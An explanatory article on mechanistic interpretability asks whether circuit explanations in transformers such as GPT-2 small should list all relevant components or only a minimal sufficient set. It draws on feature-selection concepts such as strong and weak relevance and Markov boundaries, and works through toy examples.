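# Should Circuit Explanations Include Every Relevant Component or a Minimal Sufficient Set?

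## What is a circuit explanation, and how is one judged?

A circuit explanation identifies which parts of a neural network produce one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name or closing a quotation mark. These parts, called the circuit, are a small subset of the thousands or millions in the network. Circuit explanations are part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithm a trained network runs by examining its internals. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

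Networks often have more than one route to the same output. An explanation of such a network can list every component that matters under some condition, including backup routes, or only enough components to reproduce the behaviour. Researchers use both standards and often call both "minimal". To see the difference, readers need to know how researchers draw, test and score a circuit.

### The network as a graph

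Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It holds a long list of numbers for each token and revises the lists layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's list to another's, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms each list separately. Each component adds its output to the lists instead of overwriting them, and all later components read this running total, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

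This design is easy to represent as a graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge runs from one node to another when the second reads what the first has written. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of the field still uses, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the token input and the output logits. There are far more edges, because every node feeds all the nodes downstream of it and each head has three separate inputs (two determine which tokens it looks at, and one determines what it copies). A head in the second layer has 14 possible sources and so 42 incoming edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives a total of 32,491 edges for the whole model.

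Researchers choose how finely to divide a model. Some work with whole attention heads, others with edges. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use individual neurons and residual stream channels. Here, "component" means any unit that an experiment can keep or remove, and a circuit is a subset of components proposed to explain one behaviour.

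### Ablation, and how to score a behaviour

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose the task partly because a short recipe solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". As Rai and colleagues point out, taking the difference cancels the effect of components that promote both names equally.

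To learn which components produce this score, researchers ablate some of them and measure how the score changes. Later components still need an input, so researchers overwrite an ablated component's output with something uninformative rather than delete it. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. They instead used the component's average output over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. No name repeats in those sentences, so the average preserves the grammar but removes the clue to the answer.

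A third option is resampling, which borrows the value that the component takes on one other, corrupted input. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. They then run the model on the original sentence but feed every node v a mixture:

input to v = Σ over edges e = (u, v) of [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u ]

Here i_e is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not, z_u is the output of node u in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted sentence. Setting every i_e to 1 gives the ordinary model, and setting them all to 0 gives the corrupted run. Putting corrupted values into a normal run in this way is called noising. Denoising is the reverse, where normal values are put into a corrupted run to check how much of the behaviour returns.

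The choice of replacement value can decide whether a component belongs to the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports at each position what share of the characters so far are "x". The model uses one of its edges only for the position of each token, and positions are the same for every input. The edge is indispensable under zero ablation, but resampling it makes no difference because the borrowed value is identical to the original. Both results are correct, because only zero ablation treats working out the position as part of the task. Whether a component "matters" or a circuit "suffices" therefore always depends on the kind of ablation, so a circuit's specification is incomplete without its ablation method.

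### A running example

Real circuits are too large to check by hand, so a toy example helps. Suppose a network has four components, S, A, B and D. The behaviour occurs when S is active together with at least one of A and B, and D has no effect on it. In IOI terms, S might be a head that detects the repeated name, A and B two heads that can each copy the other name to the output, and D a head that handles punctuation. Wang and colleagues consider a similar case, in which two identical chains of components are joined by an OR.

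Let F(X) be 1 if the behaviour survives when the experimenter keeps the set X and ablates everything else, and 0 otherwise.

| Kept among S, A and B | F with D ablated | F with D kept |
|---|---|---|
| S, A, B | 1 | 1 |
| S, A | 1 | 1 |
| S, B | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

Six of the sixteen subsets keep the behaviour, so they are the sufficient sets. Two of these, {S, A} and {S, B}, are minimal because they contain no smaller sufficient set. Someone could defend {S, A}, {S, B} or {S, A, B} as "the circuit", and someone who had only checked that the behaviour survives could also defend {S, A, B, D}.

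### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for choosing among such candidates. In their notation, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference after ablating everything outside C.

**Faithfulness** asks that the circuit on its own perform like the full model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

Their IOI circuit has 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before, S-Inhibition Heads (S for "subject") reduce later heads' attention to that name, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. Four other groups assist, oppose or stand in for these. The gap between the circuit's performance and the model's was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit retains 87% of it. They ablated only heads and left all the MLPs running. The model could not do the task when they knocked out all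 the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit describes only the attention heads' part in how GPT-2 small does the task.

Later work tends to rescale the score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 then means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the model.

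The 87% figure depends on how it is measured. Miller and colleagues scored the same IOI circuit under several reasonable variations. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the percentage substantially, with a median well above 100% in the variant closest to the original hypothesis. Resampling lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. The order of averaging and dividing also changed the result. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They swapped components of the published IOI circuit for others, keeping its size at 963 edges, and compared each candidate's faithfulness with how often it gave the full model's answer on fresh sentences. With resampling, the more faithful of two candidates matched the full model's answer less often in 6.1% of pairs, by 2.75 percentage points on average.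 When they computed faithfulness with average values instead, the share rose to 24.7%. The test on fresh sentences also used ablation, so the result shows that two reasonable scores disagree, but not which is closer to the undisturbed network. The disagreement is still a reason to distrust small differences in faithfulness.

These difficulties do not arise in the toy example, but faithfulness still does not distinguish between the circuits {S, A}, {S, A, B} and {S, A, B, D}. F is 1 for M and for each circuit, so all three have a gap of 0.

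**Completeness** asks that the circuit and the model continue to agree when both suffer the same damage:

for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

C∖K is the circuit without K, and M∖K is the full model without K. When K is empty, the difference between their scores is the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is also faithful. For C = {S, A} and K = {A}, the circuit without K is {S}, which scores 0, while the model without K is {S, B, D}, which scores 1 because B takes over. The difference is 1, the largest possible, so {S, A} is incomplete. Removing both S and A would not reveal this, since the circuit and the model would both drop to 0. For C = {S, A, B}, the model without K differs from the circuit without K only by the idle D, so the difference is 0 for all eight choices of K. The difference is also always 0 for {S, A, B, D}, because that set is the model itself.

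That last result explains the need for a third criterion. **Minimality**, as Wang and colleagues define it, asks that each component have some situation in which it counts:

for every v in C there should be a subset K of C∖{v} such that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

In words, the test removes K, then removes v as well, and checks whether the second removal lowers the score. D fails because removing it doesn't lower the score for any choice of K, so {S, A, B, D} is not minimal. In {S, A, B}, removing S lowers the score with K empty. Removing A has no effect while B is present, but the definition allows K = {B}, and then removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0. The same holds for B with K = {A}. So {S, A, B} is minimal in this sense, although removing just one of A and B would not lower its score. {S, A} also passes, with K empty for both components.

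| Candidate | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness | Weakest component's best minimality score | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {S, A} | 0 | 1 (K = {A}) | 1 | no |
| {S, A, B} | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| {S, A, B, D} | 0 | 0 | 0 (v = D) | no |

By symmetry, the result for {S, B} is the same as for {S, A}. The other two sufficient sets, {S, A, D} and {S, B, D}, are incomplete and also contain the useless D. {S, A, B} is the only one of the sixteen subsets that meets all three criteria. Completeness requires including the redundant component, and minimality, in this sense, allows it.

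Chang and Bergen (2025) make this plain in *Bigram Subnetworks* by restating the two criteria. They count a part of the model as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour under some ablation of the model. A circuit is then complete if it contains all the relevant parts and minimal if it contains only relevant parts. This restatement is slightly stricter than the completeness formula, though the two agree where extra components can only help, as in the toy. Suppose a model has a main component and two others that always cancel, one adding 1 to the score and the other subtracting 1. A circuit that omits both satisfies the formula, because K includes only components in the circuit, so the two still cancel in the full model. But each would change the score if the other were removed, so the restatement counts both as relevant and the circuit as incomplete.

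For the IOI circuit, completeness was much harder to meet than faithfulness. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads produced small differences between the circuit and the model, but a greedy search for the K that produced the largest difference found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit did better on minimality. For each component, there was some K for which removing the component changed the score by at least 1% of the original, though for some components the change was not much larger than that.

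They also tested a leaner circuit, without the heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer and without the backup heads, which copy the name only after the regular Name Movers are removed. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit. Judged by faithfulness alone, the lean circuit is at least as good, and it is smaller. But random knockouts and the removal of whole groups easily showed that it was incomplete, because the model kept performing after these removals and the lean circuit did not. The lean circuit corresponds roughly to {S, A}, and the full IOI circuit to {S, A, B}.

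### Two meanings of "minimal"

Much of the later literature would nevertheless choose the lean circuit and call it minimal. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a pruning algorithm that aims to find a subgraph far sparser than the original but still good at the task. A year later, Hanna and colleagues wrote that a task's circuit is generally defined as the "minimal computation subgraph" whose behaviour is faithful to the whole model's. Khadka defines minimality as the number of edges retained, and Rai and colleagues note that it is also called sparsity. None of these definitions accounts for a component that matters only after another has failed. Applied to the toy example, they yield either {S, A} or {S, B}, with no basis for preferring one, and exclude {S, A, B} because it has one component too many.

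Gao and colleagues prune a model to the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss on a task. For one task, in which the model has to close a nested list with the right number of brackets, they also removed by hand some components that looked redundant and scaled up others to compensate. They judged the redundancy harmless but warned that this step needs caution. Under the completeness criterion, they would have had to report the removed components.

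Even among those who mean "smallest", the word has several grades. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, all relative to some fixed test of faithfulness:

- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal breaks it.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it. This is the minimal sufficient set of the toy example.
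- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components.

In the toy example, {S, A, B} reaches only the first grade, because removing S breaks it but removing A does not. {S, A} reaches all four. Local minimality is the easiest grade to compare with the older criterion, since both test whether removing v does damage. Local minimality tests this with the rest of the circuit in place, which amounts to fixing K as the empty set, whereas Wang and colleagues allow any K that makes v count. B can therefore stay in the circuit under their criterion but not under local minimality.

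The size of the smallest circuit also depends on how faithful it has to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports how many edges an IOI circuit needs to reach different levels of faithfulness. For a standard model, it was 1,000 edges at 85%, 4,000 at 90% and 16,000 at 95%. For an adversarially trained model, it was 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000. The two models' circuits are therefore the same size at 85% but differ eightfold at 95%. Mueller and colleagues avoid picking a threshold by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes and comparing the areas under the resulting curves. This is a fair way to compare discovery methods, but it doesn't determine which circuit to present as the explanation.

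Chang and Bergen describe their sparse subnetwork for predicting a word from the one before it as minimal but not necessarily complete, because other, redundant parameters might produce the same predictions. They do not need those parameters for their purpose of building larger circuits from one well-understood base.

Part of the dispute over what a circuit should contain is therefore about what "minimal" means. Two researchers can agree that circuits should be minimal and still report different ones, {S, A} and {S, A, B}, each correct under the definition used. If B did not exist, both would report {S, A}, so the ambiguity appears only when a model has redundant routes. Agreeing on a definition would not settle the substantive question of whether an explanation of the behaviour should include B, which is not needed while A works but maintains the behaviour when A fails.

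## What are strong relevance, weak relevance and Markov blankets?

The question of whether to include B predates circuit research and arises whenever someone predicts one quantity from many overlapping ones, such as a diagnosis from medical measurements that partly repeat one another. Statisticians call the measurements "features", the quantity to predict the "target", and the choice of which measurements to use "feature selection". Yu, Liu and Li (2018), in *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, mention gene-expression data with tens of thousands of features and a spam-detection collection with about 16 million.

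In theory, there is no reason to leave any features out. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, start from the Bayes classifier, an ideal rule that uses the true probabilities to pick the most likely class. Extra features can never make it less accurate. But real learning algorithms have to estimate the probabilities from limited data, and extra features can make their predictions worse. In one of the paper's examples, a decision-tree program had to learn a rule that depended on three features, with three irrelevant ones mixed in. Five of the fifteen tests in its tree used irrelevant features, and its error rate was 24.3%. With only the three relevant features, the error rate fell to 11.1%.

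### Two degrees of relevance

"Relevant" had several definitions by the early 1990s. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) compared four of them, found that each gave odd results on one small example, and proposed two degrees of relevance instead. Let Y be the target, Xᵢ a feature, and Rᵢ all the features other than Xᵢ.

Xᵢ is **strongly relevant** if, for some values that can occur together,

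p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Rᵢ = rᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y | Rᵢ = rᵢ).

In words, someone who already knows every other feature can still learn something about the target from Xᵢ.

Xᵢ is **weakly relevant** if it is not strongly relevant, but there is some subset Z of Rᵢ for which

p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Z = z) ≠ p(Y = y | Z = z).

A weakly relevant feature is informative to someone who knows only the features in Z, which may be empty, but uninformative to someone who knows all the other features. A feature is **irrelevant** if it is neither strongly nor weakly relevant, which means it adds no information regardless of which other features one knows.

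Kohavi and John also describe the two degrees in terms of accuracy, calling a feature strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the Bayes classifier worse. This is close to the definition above but not identical. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, give a counterexample in which X lies between 0 and 1 and the probability that Y belongs to the positive class is X/2. X is strongly relevant because knowing it changes that probability. But the probability never exceeds one half, so the best guess is always the negative class, and removing X doesn't reduce accuracy. Nilsson and colleagues therefore keep the definition in terms of probabilities and treat influence on the classifier's decision separately.

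### The correlated XOR example

The counterexample to the earlier definitions has five features, each 0 or 1. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. The target is Y = X₁ ⊕ X₂, where ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. Only eight combinations of feature values can occur, and all are equally likely.

| Case | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ | Y |
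|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**X₁ is strongly relevant.** Suppose we know that X₂ = 0, X₃ = 0, X₄ = 1 and X₅ = 1. Cases 1 and 5 both fit, so Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Once we also know X₁, we know Y.

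**X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant.** X₄ determines X₂, so X₂ adds nothing once all the other features are known and is not strongly relevant. But if only X₁ is known, adding X₂ is enough to determine Y. Of the 16 possible sets of other features, X₂ is informative for just the four that contain X₁ but not X₄. The same holds for X₄ with the roles reversed, because Y is also 1 exactly when X₁ and X₄ match.

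**X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant.** Each determines the other's value but gives no information about Y or the other variables. Among cases with the same values of X₁, X₂ and X₄, Y is the same whether X₃ is 0 or 1.

The older definitions miss these distinctions. Under one, a feature is relevant only if it changes the probability of Y by itself. All five features are then irrelevant, because each of their values occurs equally often with Y = 0 and Y = 1. Another definition also includes information a feature gives about the other features, which makes all five relevant, even X₃. Under the remaining two, only X₁ is relevant, so X₂ and X₄ are grouped with X₃ and X₅, even though predicting Y requires X₂ or X₄.

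John and colleagues concede that features are rarely perfect opposites in real data, but common ways of encoding data have the same effect. Programmers often represent a colour with four possible values as four yes/no features, one per colour. Any three of these determine the fourth, so none is strongly relevant, even when colour alone decides the target.

### Markov blankets and boundaries

Relevance describes features one at a time. To describe a set of features that is enough for prediction, researchers use an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A **Markov blanket** of Y is a set M of features such that

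Y ⊥ (X∖M) | M,

where X is the set of all features and ⊥ means "is independent of". Someone who knows the features in M can learn nothing more about Y from the rest. The set of all features is always a blanket, since it leaves nothing out. A **Markov boundary** is a blanket with no smaller blanket inside it.

In the XOR example, a set is a blanket if it contains X₁ and at least one of X₂ and X₄. Twelve of the 32 possible sets qualify. Only two of them are boundaries, {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄}.

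Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. Yu and colleagues explain that in a causal Bayesian network, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. To see why the last group belongs, suppose that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Learning of an earthquake wouldn't by itself change how likely a burglary is, but it makes one less likely if the alarm has sounded.

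Koller and Sahami (1996), in *Toward Optimal Feature Selection*, introduced Markov blankets to feature selection. They proposed eliminating a feature if it adds little or no information beyond the remaining features, which removes both irrelevant and redundant ones. They regarded the exact version as computationally intractable and offered a fast approximation. Yu and colleagues note that this approximation is not guaranteed to find the true blanket. The first algorithm proven correct appeared four years after theirs.

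Three facts connect blankets with relevance, and short arguments from the definitions are enough to prove them for any distribution.

*Every blanket contains all the strongly relevant features.* Suppose a blanket M left out a strongly relevant feature Xᵢ. Once M is known, the remaining features add no information about Y, so the estimate of Y is the same given M alone, every feature except Xᵢ, or every feature. But strong relevance means that, for some values, adding Xᵢ to all the other features changes the estimate, so M cannot be a blanket.

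*No boundary contains an irrelevant feature.* Suppose a boundary M contained an irrelevant feature Xᵢ, and let M′ be M without Xᵢ. Given M′, Xᵢ adds no information about the target, because irrelevant features are uninformative in every context. Given both M′ and Xᵢ, the remaining features add no information either, because M is a blanket. M′ is therefore a smaller blanket, so M is not a boundary.

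*The strongly relevant features are exactly those that all boundaries share.* Every boundary contains them, by the first argument. If a feature is not strongly relevant, the set of all other features is a blanket. We can then remove features from this set until any further removal would stop it from being a blanket. The result is a boundary that doesn't contain the original feature.

A boundary may thus contain weakly relevant features, as {X₁, X₂} does, but another boundary can always do without any particular one of them.

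As with circuits, a set from which nothing can be dropped need not be the smallest one. Suppose A and B are separate coin tosses, Y is 1 if they differ, and C is a single feature that records both results. {A, B} and {C} are both boundaries, because nothing can be dropped from either, but only {C} is smallest. A smallest set can also be a poor choice. Kohavi and John describe an algorithm that looks for the fewest features that determine the diagnosis of every patient in a data set. If the data include social security numbers, the algorithm will choose only that feature, because each patient has a different number. But the number is useless for diagnosing a new patient.

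### Few features for prediction, all features for biology

Nilsson and colleagues distinguished two problems that earlier work had often confused. The **minimal-optimal** problem is to find the smallest set of features that allows the best possible classification. They define this set as the features that can change the Bayes classifier's decision. The **all-relevant** problem is to find every strongly or weakly relevant feature.

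People who build predictors usually want the minimal-optimal set, because fewer features cost less to measure and give a learning algorithm less to estimate. Nilsson and colleagues illustrated the second benefit with ten features in five pairs, with one feature in each pair a noisy copy of the other. A classifier trained on the five originals made fewer errors than the same type trained on all ten. The copies carried information about the target, but none that the originals lacked, so they only made learning harder.

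Biologists who study gene expression, the activity levels of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, often want to find out which genes take part in a disease, for example by comparing healthy and diseased tissue. The best predictors of the disease are not necessarily the most important genes. Nilsson and colleagues give the example of transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. The genes that encode them often play a part in cancer but may be active at levels too low to measure well. A minimal-optimal method will tend to leave out such a gene in favour of one with a clearer signal, so its output may depend more on the instrument than on the disease. They therefore recommend that biologists look for the all-relevant set, but warn that even this set is only a list of candidates, because a gene can help to predict a disease without having any causal role in it.

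### When is there only one boundary?

The XOR example has two Markov boundaries because X₂ and X₄ are perfect substitutes. Nilsson and colleagues proved that this cannot happen in what they call strictly positive distributions, where every combination of feature values is possible and the two classes are almost never exactly tied. Such a distribution has only one Markov boundary, which consists of the strongly relevant features and contains the minimal-optimal set. *Towards Principled Feature Selection* (Tsamardinos and Aliferis, 2003) had already connected relevance with the Markov blanket for a narrower class of distributions, those that match a Bayesian network exactly.

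The proof depends on the intersection property. Suppose X₄ adds no information about Y once X₂ and the other features are known, and X₂ adds none once X₄ and the other features are known. Then neither X₂ nor X₄ is needed, provided that every combination of values can occur. Changing X₄ with X₂ held fixed leaves the probability of Y unchanged, and so does changing X₂ with X₄ held fixed. One can get from any pair of values to any other by changing one feature at a time, so the probability is the same for all pairs.

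In the XOR example, the pair (X₂, X₄) is always (0, 1) or (1, 0). Changing one variable at a time to get from one to the other requires passing through (0, 0) or (1, 1), which never occur. The argument therefore fails here, and Y can depend on the pair even though either variable can be dropped on its own.

Adding a little noise restores it. Suppose X₄ and X₅ each take the wrong value 1% of the time, independently of everything else, which makes all 32 combinations possible. X₂ now adds information about the target even when X₄ is known, so it becomes strongly relevant. X₄ is still useful, but only when X₂ is unknown.

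| | X₄ always the opposite of X₂ | X₄ wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly relevant | X₁ | X₁, X₂ |
| Weakly relevant | X₂, X₄ | X₄ |
| Markov boundaries | {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄} | {X₁, X₂} |
| All-relevant set | X₁, X₂, X₄ | X₁, X₂, X₄ |

The noise changes every row except the last. The all-relevant set does not depend on whether a substitute is perfect or nearly so.

Uniqueness also makes the boundary simple to find in principle, by leaving out each feature in turn and keeping those whose absence makes prediction worse. For n features this takes n comparisons with the full set. The procedure fails when features have perfect substitutes. In the original XOR example it would discard both X₂ and X₄, because removing either one alone doesn't make prediction worse, and would keep only X₁, which alone predicts no better than chance. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending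 greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, point out that if every feature in a boundary has an exact copy elsewhere in the data, no feature is strongly relevant, even if the features together predict the target perfectly.

They therefore proposed dividing the weakly relevant features into two kinds. A *replaceable* feature belongs to some of the best feature sets but not to all. A *redundant* feature belongs to none of them, though it is informative in some context. X₄ is replaceable in the original example and redundant in the noisy one. Yu and Liu (2004) had earlier argued, in *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy*, that relevance alone was not enough for efficient feature selection and that redundancy had to be analyzed separately.

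### Data with many boundaries

Nilsson and colleagues argued that most practical data are strictly positive, because physical measurements nearly always contain noise. Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, instead described data with several boundaries as common in practice. They became interested because teams of cancer researchers looking for "molecular signatures", small sets of genes that predict a diagnosis or outcome, kept finding different sets that seemed to work equally well, sometimes from the same data.

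Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, showed that small samples, one suspected cause, are not the only possible one. They constructed a system of three genes, A, B and C, and a disease T that has two Markov boundaries, {A, C} and {B, C}, however much data one collects. A and B carry the same information about T without being copies of each other, just as two thermometers that agree only on whether it is freezing are interchangeable for predicting ice. In this system A is directly linked to the disease, while B only varies with it. A researcher whose method returned only {B, C} would therefore have an excellent predictor but miss A.

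The TIE* algorithm finds a first Markov boundary, removes some of its members from the data and searches again. If the new set predicts as well as the first, TIE* adds it to the list. It then tries removing other combinations. In simulated data with 72 known boundaries, it found all of them. A simpler method, which permanently deletes every gene it selects, found only one because the boundaries shared a gene, which it deleted after the first round.

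Statnikov and Aliferis then ran TIE* on artificial data designed to resemble real gene measurements, with up to 30,000 samples. The number of equally good signatures fell at first as the sample size grew, but stayed between 160 and 644 from 4,500 samples onwards. They concluded that some of the multiplicity comes from small samples and some from the biology itself. But very small differences in predictive value would produce the same pattern, so the result does not contradict the theorem about strictly positive distributions. In the noisy XOR example, {X₁, X₂} is the only boundary, yet {X₁, X₄} gives the right answer 99% of the time, so a researcher with a modest data set could not distinguish this near-substitute from an exact one.

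### Finding every relevant feature

Listing all the boundaries would not solve the all-relevant problem, because the noisy X₄ is relevant but belongs to none of them. Showing that a feature is weakly relevant requires finding a set of other features given which it is informative, and there may be only one such set. Nilsson and colleagues proved that for any feature Xᵢ and any set Z of other features, some strictly positive distribution makes Xᵢ informative given exactly Z and uninformative given any other set. In their construction, which extends the XOR idea, Y depends on whether an odd or even number of several features are "on", so knowing all but one of them reveals nothing about Y. Xᵢ is a noisy copy of the last of these features, and less noisy copies also exist. Xᵢ is therefore informative only when all the other features are known and none of the better copies are.

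Without further assumptions, a method that tests features in context must check every context. With 30 features, each feature has 29 others and therefore about 537 million contexts. The Markov boundary of a strictly positive distribution is much easier to find because strong relevance involves only one context, in which all the other features are known.

Two further assumptions make the all-relevant problem manageable:

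- **Composition:** if neither of two groups of variables is informative by itself, the two together are not informative either. This rules out XOR.
- **Weak transitivity:** if one variable depends on each of two others, those two also depend on each other, either when the linking variable is known or when it is not.

Variables that jointly follow a normal distribution satisfy both assumptions. Nilsson and colleagues proved that, under them and with enough data, a simple chain of tests finds every relevant feature. The procedure tests each feature for a direct association with Y, then tests the remaining features for an association with those already found, and repeats this until it finds no more. With 10,000 genes, 50 of them relevant, this takes at most 500,000 tests. In the XOR example, which violates composition, no feature is associated with Y by itself, so the procedure stops at the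 first step and returns nothing.

They also proved that a second algorithm works under the same assumptions. It finds the boundary, removes one member, finds the boundary of the remaining features, and repeats this for every member. In the noisy XOR example, removing X₂ makes {X₁, X₄} the new boundary, so the algorithm finds X₄. The proof does not cover XOR, but the algorithm happens to recover all three relevant features in this case.

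Boruta, a program that Miron Kursa and Witold Rudnicki published in 2010, takes a more practical approach and is widely used for gene data. It relies on a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree sees a random sample of the cases and, at every branching point, chooses from a random handful of features. Boruta works as follows:

1. It gives every real feature a "shadow", a column with the same values in shuffled order, so that any connection with the target is lost.
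2. It trains a random forest on the real and shadow features together and scores each by how much accuracy falls when that feature's values are scrambled.
3. It records a hit for every real feature that scores higher than the best shadow.
4. It repeats this with fresh shuffles. Features with significantly more hits than chance would produce are confirmed, and those with significantly fewer are rejected and removed.
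5. It stops when it has decided on every feature or reached a set number of rounds, and reports any undecided ones as tentative.

The shadows show how important a useless feature can look by chance. Boruta tests whether a feature looks more important than that, whereas a minimal-optimal method would test whether prediction gets worse without it. Weakly relevant features can pass Boruta's test because a tree will use a noisy copy of a feature at splits where the original is not among the choices.

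Boruta cannot guarantee a complete list of relevant features, since it detects only those the forest has learned to use. Close substitutes lower each other's scores, because scrambling one does little harm to trees that rely on the other. Features that matter only in combination are even harder to detect. John and colleagues trained a decision-tree program on 100 examples with ten features. The target depended on whether an odd or even number of five of the features were on, and the other five were irrelevant. The program's error rate was 50%, the same as guessing, although the five features that determined the target were all strongly relevant. When they removed features step by step and kept the changes that helped, the error fell to zero. A forest of such trees can fail in the same way, and Boruta then could not distinguish the five relevant features from their shadows.

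## How do these notions apply to the components of a neural network?

These ideas can't be carried over to circuits simply by treating each component's output as a feature and the model's answer as the target. A researcher could run the model on many sentences, record the output of every head and MLP, and look for the Markov boundary of the answer, but this fails because each component is an exact function of the components before it, which is rarely true of medical measurements.

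### Why recording activations is not enough

A trained transformer is deterministic until it samples a token from its final probabilities, so if we know the input, we learn nothing more about those probabilities by observing any head. The input tokens are therefore a Markov blanket of the output, and this blanket contains no heads or MLPs. The last state of the residual stream is another blanket, because the model computes the logits from it alone. Neither blanket shows how the model gets from the input to the answer.

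Strong and weak relevance work no better. The outputs of earlier components determine a head's output, so the head adds no information to them and cannot be strongly relevant, even if the behaviour collapses without it. Weak relevance is too broad, since any component whose output correlates with the answer qualifies, whether or not later components use it. Researchers who train classifiers to read properties from activations face the same problem, because a model may encode a property without using it for the task (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Head Gating*).

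Reading the blanket off the network's graph doesn't help either, because that blanket is the entire model. The output has no effects, so its blanket consists only of its direct causes, and the residual stream makes every component a direct cause. Mahale (2026) notes in *Explanation Multiplicity* that in the usual edge graph of GPT-2 small, the output reads from all 157 other nodes.

Exact dependence also removes the guarantee of a single boundary, because the theorem of Nilsson and colleagues requires every combination of values to be possible. Most combinations of component outputs never occur, just as X₂ and X₄ never match in the XOR example. Running the model on more sentences won't produce the missing combinations, but an experimenter can produce them by ablation, which overwrites one component's output and leaves the others alone. The relevance of a component therefore has to be defined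 by intervention.

*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) applies causal graphs and Markov blankets to the input tokens of transformers, not to the model's components. The definitions below adapt those of John and colleagues by replacing "known" with "kept" and "unknown" with "ablated".

### Relevance by removal

As before, F(X) is 1 if the behaviour survives when the experimenter keeps the set X and ablates everything else, and M is the full model. A component v is

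- **strongly relevant** if F(M∖{v}) ≠ F(M), so that removing it alone changes the result;
- **weakly relevant** if it is not strongly relevant, but there is a set R of other components for which F(M∖(R ∪ {v})) ≠ F(M∖R);
- **irrelevant** if it is neither.

In the toy example, the behaviour requires S and at least one of A and B.

| Component | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of removing it after others | Class |
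|---|---|---|---|
| S | behaviour stops | | strongly relevant |
| A | none, because B remains | behaviour stops if B is already gone | weakly relevant |
| B | none, because A remains | behaviour stops if A is already gone | weakly relevant |
| D | none | none | irrelevant |

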